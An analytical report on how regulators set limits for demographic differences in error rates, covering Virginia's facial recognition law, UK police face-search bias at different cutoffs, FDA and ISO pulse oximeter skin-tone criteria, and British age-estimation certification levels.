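The new law, *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses* in the Code of Virginia, required an algorithm to achieve at least 98% true positives on one or more relevant datasets in NIST's tests. The algorithm also had to show "minimal performance variations" across race, skin tone, ethnicity and gender.

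The bill's official summary described a stricter standard, a true positive rate of at least 98% "across all demographic groups". That would have set a minimum for each group, so no two groups could have differed by more than 2 points. The enacted text applies the 98% to a whole dataset. Suppose a dataset is 90% one group and 10% another, and an algorithm finds 99% of the first group and 89% of the second. Its overall rate is exactly 98%, so it meets the first condition despite a gap of 10 points. Whether it meets the second condition depends on what "minimal" means.

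Many people seem to have relied on the summary. Biometric Update's *Virginia facial recognition ban a signature away from being banned* reported that the bill capped errors at 2% for every group. Four years later, the *2026 Legislative Update* from the Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council, which the state uses to train prosecutors and police, repeated the summary's wording.

The state's purchasing division had to turn the two conditions into a list of approved products. The Virginia Department of General Services' *DPS Directive* (2025) made the first condition stricter by listing only algorithms that had reached 98% on at least five of NIST's datasets for one-to-one comparison, or on at least three for searches of a database. For the second condition, the directive repeated the statute's phrase without adding a number.

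An algorithm could therefore qualify on one-to-one comparisons alone, although the police mostly need to search databases. For searches, the division used results with no cutoff, which count a success whenever the right person is ranked first. Without a cutoff, a search for someone who isn't in the database always returns a wrong face, so the results are no use for judging false positives. The approved list includes two algorithms from Innovatrics, the developer in NIST's example of a very large gap in false match rates. The approved versions may differ from the one in that example, but a test of true positives would not reveal such a gap in any version.

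Virginia law required the state to review the accuracy of face recognition across demographic groups, but the review could not show how the standard worked in practice. *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025), from the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services, had no data to analyze because no police department had reported using the technology in 2023 or 2024. The reviewers then surveyed 199 departments. Of the 154 that gave usable answers, 151 said they had not used it, most often because they lacked money or had never considered it. Only eight answers cited difficulty complying with the state's policy or reporting requirements. Three departments had used it without reporting it, two to protect ongoing investigations and one because it did not know it had to report.

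The Virginia State Police stopped using their software in March 2024, and their *Facial Recognition Technology Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists zero searches for 2025. The small city of Bristol started using Clearview AI's software in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Virginia police dept. launches facial recognition program under strict oversight*, but this was too late for the review to cover.

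The 2022 law, including its 98% standard, expired on July 1, 2026. For campus police, the Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty* has returned to the 2021 rule, which bans the purchase or use of face recognition unless a statute expressly authorizes it. Recording Law's *Virginia Biometric Privacy Laws* (2026) describes the same change for local police.

A 2020 Washington State law instead requires vendors to let outsiders test their software for unfair differences in performance between groups, and to plan repairs if the tests find any. Independent testers can look for problems that NIST's datasets miss, including gaps in false positives, and a bad result leads to repairs rather than just exclusion from an approved list. But the law doesn't set a maximum difference either, so a vendor can accept a tester's measurements and still deny that the difference is unfair.

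### One algorithm at five cutoffs

The best public evidence on such a gap comes from the UK. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the version of Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan that British police use to search the Police National Database. The laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, used photos of 401 volunteers recruited from acting agencies and the police cadets. It searched for them among about 180,000 custody photos, split evenly between women and men and between Asian, Black and White people. It ran 3,513 searches with another photo of the volunteer in the database and 3,914 without one.

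| Cutoff | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate, Asian (%) | 97.9 | 99.2 | 99.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| True positive rate, Black (%) | 86.9 | 96.8 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 99.8 |
| True positive rate, White (%) | 91.3 | 96.9 | 98.7 | 99.1 | 99.7 |
| False positive rate, Asian (%) | 0.0 | 0.2 | 4.0 | 18.6 | 43.7 |
| False positive rate, Black (%) | 0.0 | 0.6 | 5.5 | 23.7 | 51.0 |
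| False positive rate, White (%) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.04 | 2.4 | 11.6 |
| Black minus White false positive rate (points) | 0.0 | 0.6 | 5.5 | 21.3 | 39.4 |
| Black ÷ White false positive rate | – | – | 138 | 9.9 | 4.4 |

When the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, published the results in December 2025, news reports quoted the false positive rates of 4.0%, 5.5% and 0.04%, which apply only at a cutoff of 0.80. At 0.90 there were no false positives in any group, but the true positive rates for Asian and Black volunteers differed by 11 percentage points.

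A law might allow a gap of at most 5 percentage points between ethnic groups in each error rate. Under that law, this software would fail at a cutoff of 0.90 because of the gap in true positive rates, pass at 0.85, and fail at 0.80 and below because of the gap in false positive rates. A regulator who tested it without asking which cutoff the police used could pass or fail it.

As the cutoff falls from 0.80 to 0.70, the difference between the Black and White false positive rates grows sevenfold, while their ratio falls from 138 to 4.4. The ratio of 138 is also imprecise, because the White rate of 0.04% has a standard error of 0.04%, as it would if all the false positives in that group came from searches for a single volunteer. The Black rate was clearly higher, but the data don't show whether it was 50 or 500 times as high.

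Reporting false positive rates by ethnicity alone hides large differences between women and men. At a cutoff of 0.80, the rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. At 0.70, it was 71.6% for Black women and 8.4% for White men.

This software would have done very well on Virginia's main measure. With no cutoff, it ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. Even at a cutoff of 0.80, where the false positive rate for Black women was 9.9%, the true positive rate was above 98% for women and men in all three ethnic groups. The stricter rule in the bill's summary would not have revealed the problem either. But the volunteers' photos were generally good, and the software would probably find fewer people from blurred security footage.

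The laboratory had no maximum gap to apply. It counts a system as equitable if the groups do not differ, if the difference is not statistically significant, or if the difference has no consequences for the people involved. The second criterion makes a system more likely to pass when the test is small. At a threshold of 0.85, for example, the false positive rate was 1.2% for Black women and zero for White women. The laboratory considered this difference too small for its test to confirm.

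### The size of the database

As in NIST's example of one-to-many searches, false matches become more common as the database grows. If p is a group's false positive rate with 180,000 photos, and each photo carries an independent risk of a false match, the rate with k times as many photos is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The table applies this formula to the Black and White rates at a cutoff of 0.80, assuming the mix of people in the database stays the same.

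| Photos in database | White false positive rate | Black false positive rate | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18,000 | 0.004% | 0.6% | 0.6 | 141 |
| 180,000 (as tested) | 0.04% | 5.5% | 5.5 | 138 |
| 1.8 million | 0.4% | 43% | 43 | 108 |
| 18 million | 3.9% | 99.7% | 96 | 25 |

The real increase would be smaller, because some faces are easily confused with many others while most are not. Even so, a system that meets a 5-point limit with a small database can far exceed it with a large one. The Police National Database holds more than 19 million custody photos, over 100 times as many as the test database. Searches of it are therefore likely to have higher false positive rates at any given cutoff than the published ones, although the mix of people in it is also different.

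A legal limit therefore has to specify both the cutoff and the size of the database. It can't set one cutoff for every police force, because a score of 0.80 from one company's algorithm does not mean the same as 0.80 from another's. A workable rule would require testing the algorithm at the cutoff each force uses, on a database similar in size and composition to the one it searches.

A false match usually resembles the person in the submitted photo, so the mix of people in those photos affects who is wrongly matched. The laboratory estimated who would be wrongly returned if that mix had the same breakdown by ethnicity and sex as arrests in England and Wales. At a cutoff of 0.70, Black women would make up 9% of the top-ranked wrong faces, compared with about 1% of arrests. White men would make up 29% of those faces, compared with 69% of arrests.

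### How the police chose their cutoff

Police leaders first learned of the bias in September 2024, according to DESIblitz. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates forces across the UK, ordered a higher cutoff that would greatly reduce the bias. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision a month later. Wilding and Boffey revealed the episode in December 2025 in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. According to Briefly's digest of their story, the higher cutoff cut the share of searches with a potential match from 56% to 14%, and the Home Office and the council would not say which cutoff was now in use.

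The drop from 56% to 14% was a large loss of leads for the police, but it doesn't measure how many good leads they lost, because a "potential match" counts whether or not it is the right person. In the laboratory's test, raising the cutoff from 0.70 to 0.90 lowered the true positive rate only from 99.8% to 91.9%, while the false positive rate fell from 32.6% to zero. If real searches behaved like that, most of the lost leads would have been wrong. But if poor photos also give correct matches low scores, the police may have lost many real suspects. Someone would have to check a sample of the lost leads to find out, and should do so before anyone decides to accept a known bias.

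The police could also have reduced the bias without losing leads by updating the software. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* found that they were running version 5.5 when version 5.9 was available. Cognitec said its upgrades had significantly reduced bias, but as the vendor it has an interest in saying so.

The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police, and called this "disappointing". Quinn reported that it asked the Home Office for "urgent clarity". The APCC, which represents the elected commissioners who oversee police forces, described a "concerning in-built bias" and criticized the lack of adequate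 safeguards. In August 2026 the ICO was still urging forces to follow its recommendations on face recognition (Muncaster, 2026, *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll*).

### The person wrongly stopped

A true positive rate measures how often the system finds the person the police are looking for when that person is in the database, so Virginia's 98% standard mainly protected the police against missing a suspect. Only the false positive rate measures the error that harms people who are wrongly matched. As with reoffending scores, if the benefit at stake is being left alone, equal opportunity requires equal false positive rates.

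The harm from a false match can be severe. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes a Tennessee grandmother who spent nearly six months in jail because of a face recognition result. It also describes a retailer whose staff confronted customers because of false matches and searched an 11-year-old girl. Human review can prevent some of these outcomes. Virginia required a second examiner to confirm a match and barred police from using a match to establish probable cause for a warrant. British officers check the faces that a search returns. The laboratory did not test how well such checks work.

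True positives matter more when being found helps the person. Virginia also allowed searches for missing people, crime victims and patients who could not identify themselves. If the software recognises people from one group less often, fewer of them get help.

A false match in live face recognition puts passers-by at risk, rather than people whose photos are in a custody database. In live recognition, cameras scan a crowd and software compares each face with a watchlist of people the police want to find. In 2024 officers stopped Shaun Thompson, a community worker in London, after the software mistook him for his brother, who was on the Metropolitan Police's watchlist (CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy*).

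The live system appears much more accurate than the database tool. POST, the UK Parliament's science research office, reports that 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 live alerts in 2024–25 were correct. False positives were 0.0003% of faces scanned, at a cutoff of 0.6. With rates that low, a limit stated in percentage points would have no effect, because even a group with ten times the average rate would differ from the average by only about 0.003 points. A limit on false positives in live recognition has to be a ratio or a very low maximum for every group.

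Gathering enough errors to compare groups is also hard. The National Physical Laboratory (2023) tested the Metropolitan Police's live system with a watchlist of about 178,000 images. The system produced no false positives at cutoffs of 0.64 or above, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*. At 0.60 to 0.62 it produced eight, with no statistically significant difference between groups. This is weak evidence that the system treats groups equally, because even a seven-to-one split of the eight errors between two groups of equal size would not have been significant at the usual 5% level. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, also told MPs that the test was a snapshot of one version of one system.

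Thompson and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the Metropolitan Police in court. In *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), the High Court ruled for the police. The judgment gives little guidance on how large a gap in errors the law would tolerate. Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues explain that the judges had to decide only whether the police's policy was clear enough about who could be targeted, when and where. The court said the risk of race discrimination was "no more than faintly asserted", according to Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*.

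### The UK government's plans

In November 2026 the UK government promised legislation. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) says that police technology must undergo rigorous independent testing for bias by age, gender and race. A statutory code of practice will set detailed standards. A new watchdog will oversee the technology's use, and in extreme cases could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using it. An injunction would be a stronger penalty than those in Virginia or Washington, but the government has not proposed a tolerance the watchdog could use to decide when a force has breached the rules.

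The Home Office has also bought a new algorithm for searching custody photos. Forces can adopt it from 2027, more than two years after police leaders learned about the old one. After the laboratory tested the replacement, the department said the algorithm had "no statistically significant" bias, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. By November 2026 the department was calling it "without bias", a stronger claim than a test of statistical significance can support.

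William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who currently oversees police use of biometrics, welcomed the plans but found them short on detail. In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asks who will judge whether a particular use of the technology is acceptable, and how national technical standards will emerge. When he published the statement on November 17, the government had not yet put the bill before Parliament.

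## Pulse oximeters and skin tone

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has proposed a limit on how differently a pulse oximeter may read blood oxygen in people with dark and light skin. The limit applies to measurement error, which can be small or large, rather than to the rate of yes-or-no mistakes such as false matches. It is still relevant to equal opportunity because doctors and patients act on the reading, and an overestimate of a point or two can hide a dangerous lack of oxygen.

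### How an overestimate hides low oxygen

A pulse oximeter is usually a clip worn on a finger. It estimates oxygen saturation, the percentage of the blood's hemoglobin that is carrying oxygen, by shining red and infrared light through the finger. Hemoglobin absorbs the two in different proportions depending on whether it is carrying oxygen, so the device compares how much of each gets through and converts the ratio into a percentage. The skin pigment melanin also absorbs red light, and *The 2023 wearable photoplethysmography roadmap* suggests that this may push readings up in darker skin. The accurate alternative is to analyze blood drawn from an artery, which is slower and more invasive.

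If the positive decision is treatment, the people who merit it are those whose oxygen is actually low. Suppose a clinic treats anyone with a reading below 92%. On average, its oximeter is accurate for patients with light skin and reads 1.5 points too high for patients with dark skin. In both groups, individual readings are normally distributed around the average with a standard deviation of 2 points.

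| True saturation | Missed, light skin | Missed, dark skin | Gap in false negative rates (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91% | 31% | 60% | 29 |
| 90% | 16% | 40% | 24 |
| 88% | 2% | 11% | 8 |
| 86% | 0.1% | 1.2% | 1 |

The clinic has in effect set a stricter cutoff for patients with dark skin, whose true saturation must fall to 90.5% before their average reading reaches 92%. Patients with light skin are more likely to be treated when they don't need it. At a true saturation of 94%, the clinic would treat 16% of patients with light skin and 4% of those with dark skin.

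The same gap in measurement error can therefore produce different gaps in false-negative rates, depending on how many patients are near the cutoff and how much the readings scatter. A device with half the scatter would miss 2% of light-skinned and 31% of dark-skinned patients with a true saturation of 90%. It would miss fewer patients in both groups, but the gap between them would grow from 24 to 29 percentage points.

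In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) tested five fingertip models that England's National Health Service had given to Covid patients to use at home. They compared 11,018 readings with blood samples from 903 intensive care patients. On average, the devices read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher in darker skin than in lighter skin. The health service had told patients at home to seek help at a reading of 94% or less. When true saturation was 92% or less, the devices showed more than 94% in 7.6% to 62.2% of cases for darker skin, depending on the model, and in 1.2% to 26.9% for lighter skin. This false negative rate was 2.3 to 7.1 times as high for darker skin as for lighter skin. People at home are less ill than intensive care patients, so their error rates may differ.

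Larger studies of hospital records have found similar results. Abrams (2025), in *Bias in measuring blood oxygen in patients with dark skin*, cites a review of 207,464 patients in which oximeters were 67% more likely to miss low oxygen in Black patients than in White ones, even though the average bias was only about 1.2 points.

Not every device has the problem. *Assessment of skin pigmentation-related bias in pulse oximetry readings among adults* pooled nine studies of a single model and found one significant difference between dark and light skin, of 0.28 points. *Accuracy and Bias of Pulse Oximetry in the Intensive Care Unit* tested three models and could not demonstrate a skin-tone bias in any of them, although the estimates were very uncertain. Random error was the bigger concern in that study. A hospital that subtracted a point or two from every dark-skinned patient's reading would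 overcorrect some devices.

### What the 2013 test could miss

The FDA's previous guidance, from 2013, asked manufacturers to test an oximeter on at least 10 healthy people. At least two of them, or 15% if that was more, had to be "darkly pigmented", but the guidance did not say how to measure pigmentation. The main criterion combined all the errors into one number, the root mean square error (A<sub>rms</sub>), which is the square root of the average squared error. It had to be 3 points or less.

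This test can pass a badly biased device. Suppose an oximeter is right on average for eight light-skinned volunteers and reads 4 points too high for two dark-skinned ones, with a standard deviation of 2 points in both groups. Its root mean square error is

√(0.8 × 2² + 0.2 × (4² + 2²)) = 2.7

Many manufacturers didn't report whom they had tested. Sleep Review describes a study of the summaries that the FDA publishes when it clears a device. Only 25% of the summaries since 2016 contained any term relating to race, ethnicity or skin color, up from 4.1% before the guidance.

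### The FDA's draft limits

In January 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), which recommends at least 150 healthy adults and at least 3,000 pairs of readings. The volunteers breathe air with less and less oxygen, which lowers their saturation in steps toward 70%. At each step, researchers take arterial blood and compare it with what the oximeter shows at that moment. The device should then meet three criteria:

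- Its root mean square error is below 3 points.
- The researchers sort volunteers into three groups by skin tone. Between any two groups, the difference in average error is less than 1.5 points when true saturation is above 85%, and less than 3.5 points when it is between 70% and 85%.
- The same limits apply to the change in average error across 100 degrees of an instrument's skin-tone scale, which is roughly the distance from light to dark skin.

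The manufacturer has to show each result with 95% confidence. A measured gap of 1.4 points would normally fail, because the range of plausible true values would extend past 1.5.

The looser limit at low saturation does little harm if doctors act at 92%, since a patient whose true saturation is 80% will almost always get a reading below that. It matters more at lower cutoffs. With a cutoff of 88% and the same scatter as before, a device that read 3.5 points too high in dark skin would miss 40% of dark-skinned patients whose true saturation was 84%, compared with 2% of light-skinned patients at the same saturation.

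The draft's recommendations are not binding, but they give manufacturers an incentive to follow them. A manufacturer that meets the skin-tone criteria can say on the label that its device performs comparably across skin tones, and the FDA intends to publish a list of such devices. The FDA also encourages manufacturers of oximeters already on the market to submit skin-tone data, and generally plans to review these submissions within 30 days if the device hasn't changed. The recommendations don't cover oximeters sold for "general wellness", which according to MedTech Dive include many of those sold in pharmacies and online shops.

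### Skin tone as a measurement

NIST's identity rule tells providers to compare groups by skin tone without saying where one group ends and the next begins. The FDA draft is much more exact. A researcher first matches each volunteer's forehead to the Monk Skin Tone scale, a chart of ten shades, and places the person in one of three groups: shades 1 to 4, 5 to 7 or 8 to 10. Each group must contain at least a quarter of the volunteers. An instrument then measures the skin's lightness, L\*, and its yellowness, b\*, which give a figure called the individual typology angle:

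angle = arctan((L\* − 50)/b\*)

Skin with a lightness of 65 and a yellowness of 15 has an angle of 45 degrees, which counts as light. With a lightness of 35 and the same yellowness, the angle is −45 degrees, which counts as dark.

The instrument provides a check on skin tone judged by eye. *The performance of 11 fingertip pulse oximeters during hypoxemia* reports that researchers using an older visual scale often classed people as darkly pigmented when their instrument readings indicated lighter skin. Such mistakes make an oximeter look fairer than it is. If it reads 3 points too high in dark skin, and half of the "dark" group has medium skin with no error, the measured gap is only 1.5 points. Under the draft, at least half of the darkest Monk group should therefore have an angle of −50 degrees or lower.

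The instrument also takes a reading where the sensor's light enters the skin, which may differ in color from the forehead. The third criterion uses this reading to fit a trend across all the volunteers, so it doesn't depend on where the boundaries between groups are set. A trend can understate a problem that appears only in the darkest skin, which the group comparison is more likely to catch.

Race would be a poor substitute for either measure in a laboratory test. Researchers running a hospital study in San Francisco told an FDA advisory panel that skin tones overlapped across racial categories, according to the minutes of the *Anesthesiology and Respiratory Therapy Devices Panel Meeting* (2024). But studies of harm to patients have often had to rely on race, so their results are hard to convert into degrees of skin tone. This makes it harder to say how much harm a given gap on the FDA's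 scale would cause.

### The 2026 international standard

ISO finished its own revision first, publishing *Medical electrical equipment* (2026) on April 10, 2026, to replace the 2017 edition. The new edition lowers the maximum allowed root mean square error and requires more participants with a wider range of skin tones. For the first time, it also requires manufacturers to determine "differential bias", which is how much a device's average error depends on a factor such as pigmentation. ISO sells the full text, and the public preview lists these changes but not the new numerical limits.

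The FDA's limits were still a proposal in June 2026, when the agency's *Pulse Oximeters* web page listed the January 2025 draft as the latest step.

| | FDA, 2013 | FDA draft, 2025 | ISO, 2017 | ISO, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum participants | 10 | 150 | 10 | higher than in 2017 (24 in a 2025 draft) |
| Participants with dark skin | 2, or 15% if more | 25% in Monk shades 8–10 | 2 | more diverse than in 2017 (6 in Monk shades 8–10 in the 2025 draft) |
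| Maximum root mean square error | 3 points | under 3 points, with 95% confidence | 4 points | lower than in 2017 |
| Limit on the skin-tone gap | none | 1.5 points above 85% saturation, 3.5 points at 70–85% | none | manufacturers must determine the gap |

The figures from ISO's 2025 draft come from *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements*, a pilot study whose researchers used them to plan their sample.

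### Thirty-four oximeters and one pass

*Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment* (2025) shows how much depends on the choice of rule. The study tested 34 common oximeters in the laboratory and judged them by the existing criteria and by those its researchers expected from ISO and the FDA. With 24 volunteers per device, the results were:

| Criteria | Devices that passed, of 34 |
|---|---|
| ISO, 2017 | 28 |
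| FDA, 2013 | 22 |
| ISO, expected | 21 |
| FDA, expected | 1 |

The 33 oximeters that failed the expected FDA criteria were not necessarily all biased. Twelve had already failed the 2013 limit on overall error, which has nothing to do with skin tone. The other 21 met the 2013 limit but failed the expected criteria. Only 11 of all 34 devices read higher in dark skin than in light skin across the whole range of saturation, so at least 10 of the 21 must have failed without showing that pattern. The most likely reason is that 24 people are too few to prove that a gap is small.

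A rough model shows how strong this effect is. Suppose volunteers' average errors have a standard deviation of 1.2 points. A rule can require either the measured gap between two skin-tone groups or the gap's whole 95% confidence interval to fall within the 1.5-point limit. The table gives a device's chance of passing for one pair of groups.

| True gap (points) | Measured gap, 8 people per group | 95% confidence, 8 per group | 95% confidence, 50 per group |
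|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 41% | almost 100% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 30% | 99% |
| 1.0 | 80% | 12% | 55% |
| 1.5 | 50% | 2% | 2% |
| 2.0 | 20% | 0.3% | almost 0% |

With eight people in each group, a perfectly fair oximeter would fail more often than it passed. The FDA's criteria involve several comparisons, so its overall chance of passing would be even lower. With 150 volunteers, or 50 in each group, the same oximeter would almost certainly pass. *Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment* likewise found that more devices passed when the cohort was larger than 24. When the FDA published the draft, it said that some oximeters already on sale might meet its criteria, and a result from 24 volunteers is weak evidence against that.

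The 34-device study also simulated drawing different cohorts from its volunteers and found that 18 devices could pass or fail depending on who was included. A manufacturer could exploit this by choosing favorable volunteers or by repeating a failed test until the device passed. In the model, a device with a true gap of exactly 1.5 points has a 50% chance of passing if the rule uses the measured gap, and an 88% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. If the rule requires 95% confidence, the chance of passing at least once in three attempts is about 7%.

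The FDA draft provides some protection against manufacturers hand-picking volunteers. It recommends that they enroll volunteers consecutively from the available pool, exclude anyone whose data they used to calibrate the device, and count everyone who enrolled, even if some readings are missing.

### Where the limits came from

The FDA first proposed the figures of 1.5 and 3.5 points in a 2023 discussion paper, *Approach for Improving the Performance Evaluation of Pulse Oximeter Devices*. The paper justified them by citing the "current limits of the pulse oximeter technology" and did not derive them from the number of patients a gap of that size would harm. The introduction to the ISO standard likewise describes its requirements as "achievable within the limits of existing technology".

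The 2025 draft kept the same figures but changed how they are applied. The 2023 version applied them to the estimated gap in a study that might have only 24 people. The draft requires 95% confidence, which is much stricter for the manufacturer, and 150 people, which gives a good device a fair chance of passing. At the 2024 panel meeting, the FDA's statistician had defended the smaller sample as enough for oximeters with a root mean square error of 2.5 points or less. By the same account, a device would need a true error of about 2.1 to 2.5 points to have an 80% chance of showing that its error was below 3 points.

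A limit based on harm would probably be lower than 1.5 points. Martin and colleagues found gaps between skin tones 90 degrees apart. Over the FDA's 100 degrees, those gaps would be roughly 0.7 to 1.7 points, so at least one of the oximeters would have a measured gap within the limit, even though all of them missed low oxygen at least twice as often in darker skin. In the clinic example, keeping the gap in false negative rates to 5 points for patients at 90% saturation would require a limit of about 0.4 points. Under the model's assumptions, proving that a perfectly fair device met that limit would take about 200 volunteers in each skin-tone group. A limit based on what current devices can do is easier to test and leaves more oximeters eligible for the label, but the FDA would need to lower it as the technology improves.

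Manufacturers object more to the testing than to the figure. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that the trade associations AdvaMed and MDMA complained that the draft departs from the ISO standards it cites. AdvaMed also said that the FDA had increased clinical testing without sufficient rationale. The complaint about inconsistency is reasonable, since a company selling worldwide may have to satisfy two different tests. AdvaMed's objection to more testing is weaker, because a small study mostly hurts the manufacturers of good devices if the FDA keeps its confidence requirement.

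Some critics worry that stricter rules could make oximeters more expensive and harder to get. Michael Lipnick and colleagues raised this concern in a medical journal article that Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines* summarizes. They welcomed the draft as a great step forward but warned that it could have unintended consequences, including this one, if the FDA does not refine it. Abrams, who works for the consumer group Public Citizen, replied that price is not strongly related to accuracy. In tests of 33 devices costing from $10 to $5,999, several cheap ones did as well as expensive ones. Those results give little indication of how much a 150-person study would add to the price of a $10 device.

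Abrams supported the stricter criteria but wanted firmer consequences, including recalls of the least accurate oximeters. He noted that the FDA had not recalled any for poor accuracy. He also wanted the label to state the measured difference between very light and very dark skin and the number of people tested. Under the draft's wording, devices with gaps of 0.2 points and 1 point could carry the same statement, so a hospital choosing between them would have to look for the difference in the technical data.

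## Age checks certified by a minimum for each group

The FDA's draft limits how much an oximeter's errors may differ between skin tones. British certifiers of age-checking software also started with a limit on the gap between groups, but later dropped it. Under the scheme they published in 2025, testers report the software's accuracy for each group and compare it with the local regulator's minimum, if there is one.

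### Who each error harms

Shops and websites use software that estimates customers' ages from images of their faces. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) reports that most of the algorithms tested for NIST on photos of 18- to 24-year-olds were wrong by two to five years on average. A shop that may not sell alcohol to anyone under 18 therefore uses a higher cutoff, the "challenge age", which is often 25. If the software estimates that a customer is 25 or older, the sale goes ahead; otherwise, the customer has to show ID.

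The positive decision is to allow a sale without further checks, which adults merit. A false positive is a child whom the software accepts, and a false negative is an adult who has to show ID. Standards writers generally consider false positives worse because they can harm a child, while false negatives only inconvenience an adult.

That is a fair description for an adult carrying a driving license. But Allen, McColl and colleagues (2022), in *Measurement of Age Assurance Technologies*, a study for the ICO, point out that software that works poorly on darker skin may ask darker-skinned customers for ID more often, which they regard as racial discrimination. Allen, McColl and colleagues (2023) held workshops for a second study of the same title, for the ICO and the communications regulator Ofcom. Participants warned that strict limits could exclude adults in groups that are less likely to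 have identity documents.

A rule also has to say whether errors are defined by the legal age or the challenge age. NIST's *daon 001*, a results page for one algorithm, defines false negatives by the challenge age. If the software correctly judges a customer to be 20 and the shop asks for ID, NIST counts no error, because the customer is under the challenge age of 25. An equal opportunity rule for adults would have to count this as an error, because the customer is legally entitled to buy the drink.

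### What outcome error parity covers

Age-check standards use the term "outcome error parity" for the idea that errors should fall evenly on different groups. Allen and colleagues list several criteria for it. For yes-or-no decisions, they list equal true positive rates (which they identify as equal opportunity), equal false positive rates, and predictive parity. For estimates in years, one criterion compares the groups' average error size, regardless of direction, and another compares their average error after overestimates and underestimates cancel out.

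A product can satisfy one of these and badly fail another. Suppose software overestimates the age of women and girls by a year on average and underestimates the age of men and boys by a year. Its errors in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three years. The average size of the errors is then the same for both sexes. But with a challenge age of 25, a 17-year-old girl has about a 1% chance of buying alcohol without ID, and a 17-year-old boy about a 0.13% chance. Hanaoka and colleagues consider average error size a poor measure for age limits because it does not show how many estimates are far too high.

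Testers of age checks have a big advantage over evaluators of reoffending scores, because a birth certificate settles a person's age, whereas an arrest record leaves doubt about who committed a crime. Testers can also recruit the same mix of ages from every group, so differences in base rates need not distort the comparison. The main difficulty is finding enough children, and participants in the 2023 workshops described a shortage of ethically obtained test images of under-18s with reliable ages.

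### The tolerances that disappeared

The Age Check Certification Scheme, a British organization that certifies these products, set a tolerance of 0.25 years for differences between groups in its first requirements for age estimation in 2020. It had consulted the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which said that the differences had to be "negligible", but that the word had no definition and the courts would ultimately decide.

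In 2022 Allen and colleagues suggested a different figure, requiring outcome error parity "within 3%" at four of their five proposed levels of confidence. Those four levels had false positive rates below 15%, 10%, 5% and 1%. The lowest level, for people who state their own age, had no tolerances. They introduced these figures with a reference to the working draft of ISO/IEC 27566, the international standard for age checks. The draft's suggested tolerances had not gone out for wide consultation.

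The 3% could mean a difference or a ratio, and it could apply to any of the criteria. If it means a gap of 3 percentage points between false positive rates, it is very loose at the strictest level. For example, software might wrongly accept 0.5% of children in a group that makes up 85% of the test, and 3.4% of children in a second group that makes up the rest. Its overall rate would be 0.94% and the gap would be 2.9 points, so it would meet both limits even though children in the smaller group would be nearly seven times as likely to get through.

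The 2023 study dropped the 3% limit and made outcome error parity a secondary measure that providers should report, with no set tolerance. Allen and colleagues thought it might be impractical to set tolerances for all the secondary measures, and considered publishing the figures or rating them red, amber or green. ISO/IEC's *Information technology, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2023), a December 2023 working draft of the standard's second part, requires test reports to include data on parity but leaves regulators to decide what difference is acceptable.

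These documents are not independent. Tony Allen, the lead author of both studies, founded the certification scheme, and he and his co-authors used the first study when they contributed to the ISO drafts. In 2022 they called the absence of any tolerance "unwelcome" because it might lead to bad outcomes for groups that equality law protects. The decision on tolerance passed to regulators, though nobody seems to have shown that this objection was wrong.

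### Four levels of accuracy

The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Certification Scheme for Age Assurance Systems and Components* (2025), or ACCS 1:2025, replaced the 2020 requirements. It certifies products at four levels. Providers can use smaller samples than the standard sizes if they plan the statistical analysis in advance.

| Level | Minimum accuracy | Standard sample | Reduced sample, total | Reduced sample, each main group |
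|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 80% | 30 | 60 | 10 |
| Effective | 90% | 300 in one demographic group | 150 | 25 |
| Highly Effective | 95% | 300 in each of three skin tones and both genders | 400 | 50 |
| Strict | 99% | 3,000 across several groups | 1,000 | 100 |

At the Basic level, the "reduced" sample is the larger one. The accuracy figures are much lower than those in the 2023 study and the ISO draft, which ranged from 90% to 99.99%. The strictest level now allows one error in 100 instead of one in 10,000. The higher figures would have been very hard to test. Allen and colleagues estimated that the top levels needed tens of thousands of test subjects.

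Accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct, so it combines false positives and false negatives. Suppose half of each test group are adults. The software could reach 95% accuracy in one group by accepting every adult and 10% of the children, and 95% in another by refusing every child and 10% of the adults. Both groups would meet a 95% minimum for accuracy, even though their true positive rates, 1.00 and 0.90, differ by 10 points. Testers must report the two kinds of error separately, but the levels do not depend on either rate.

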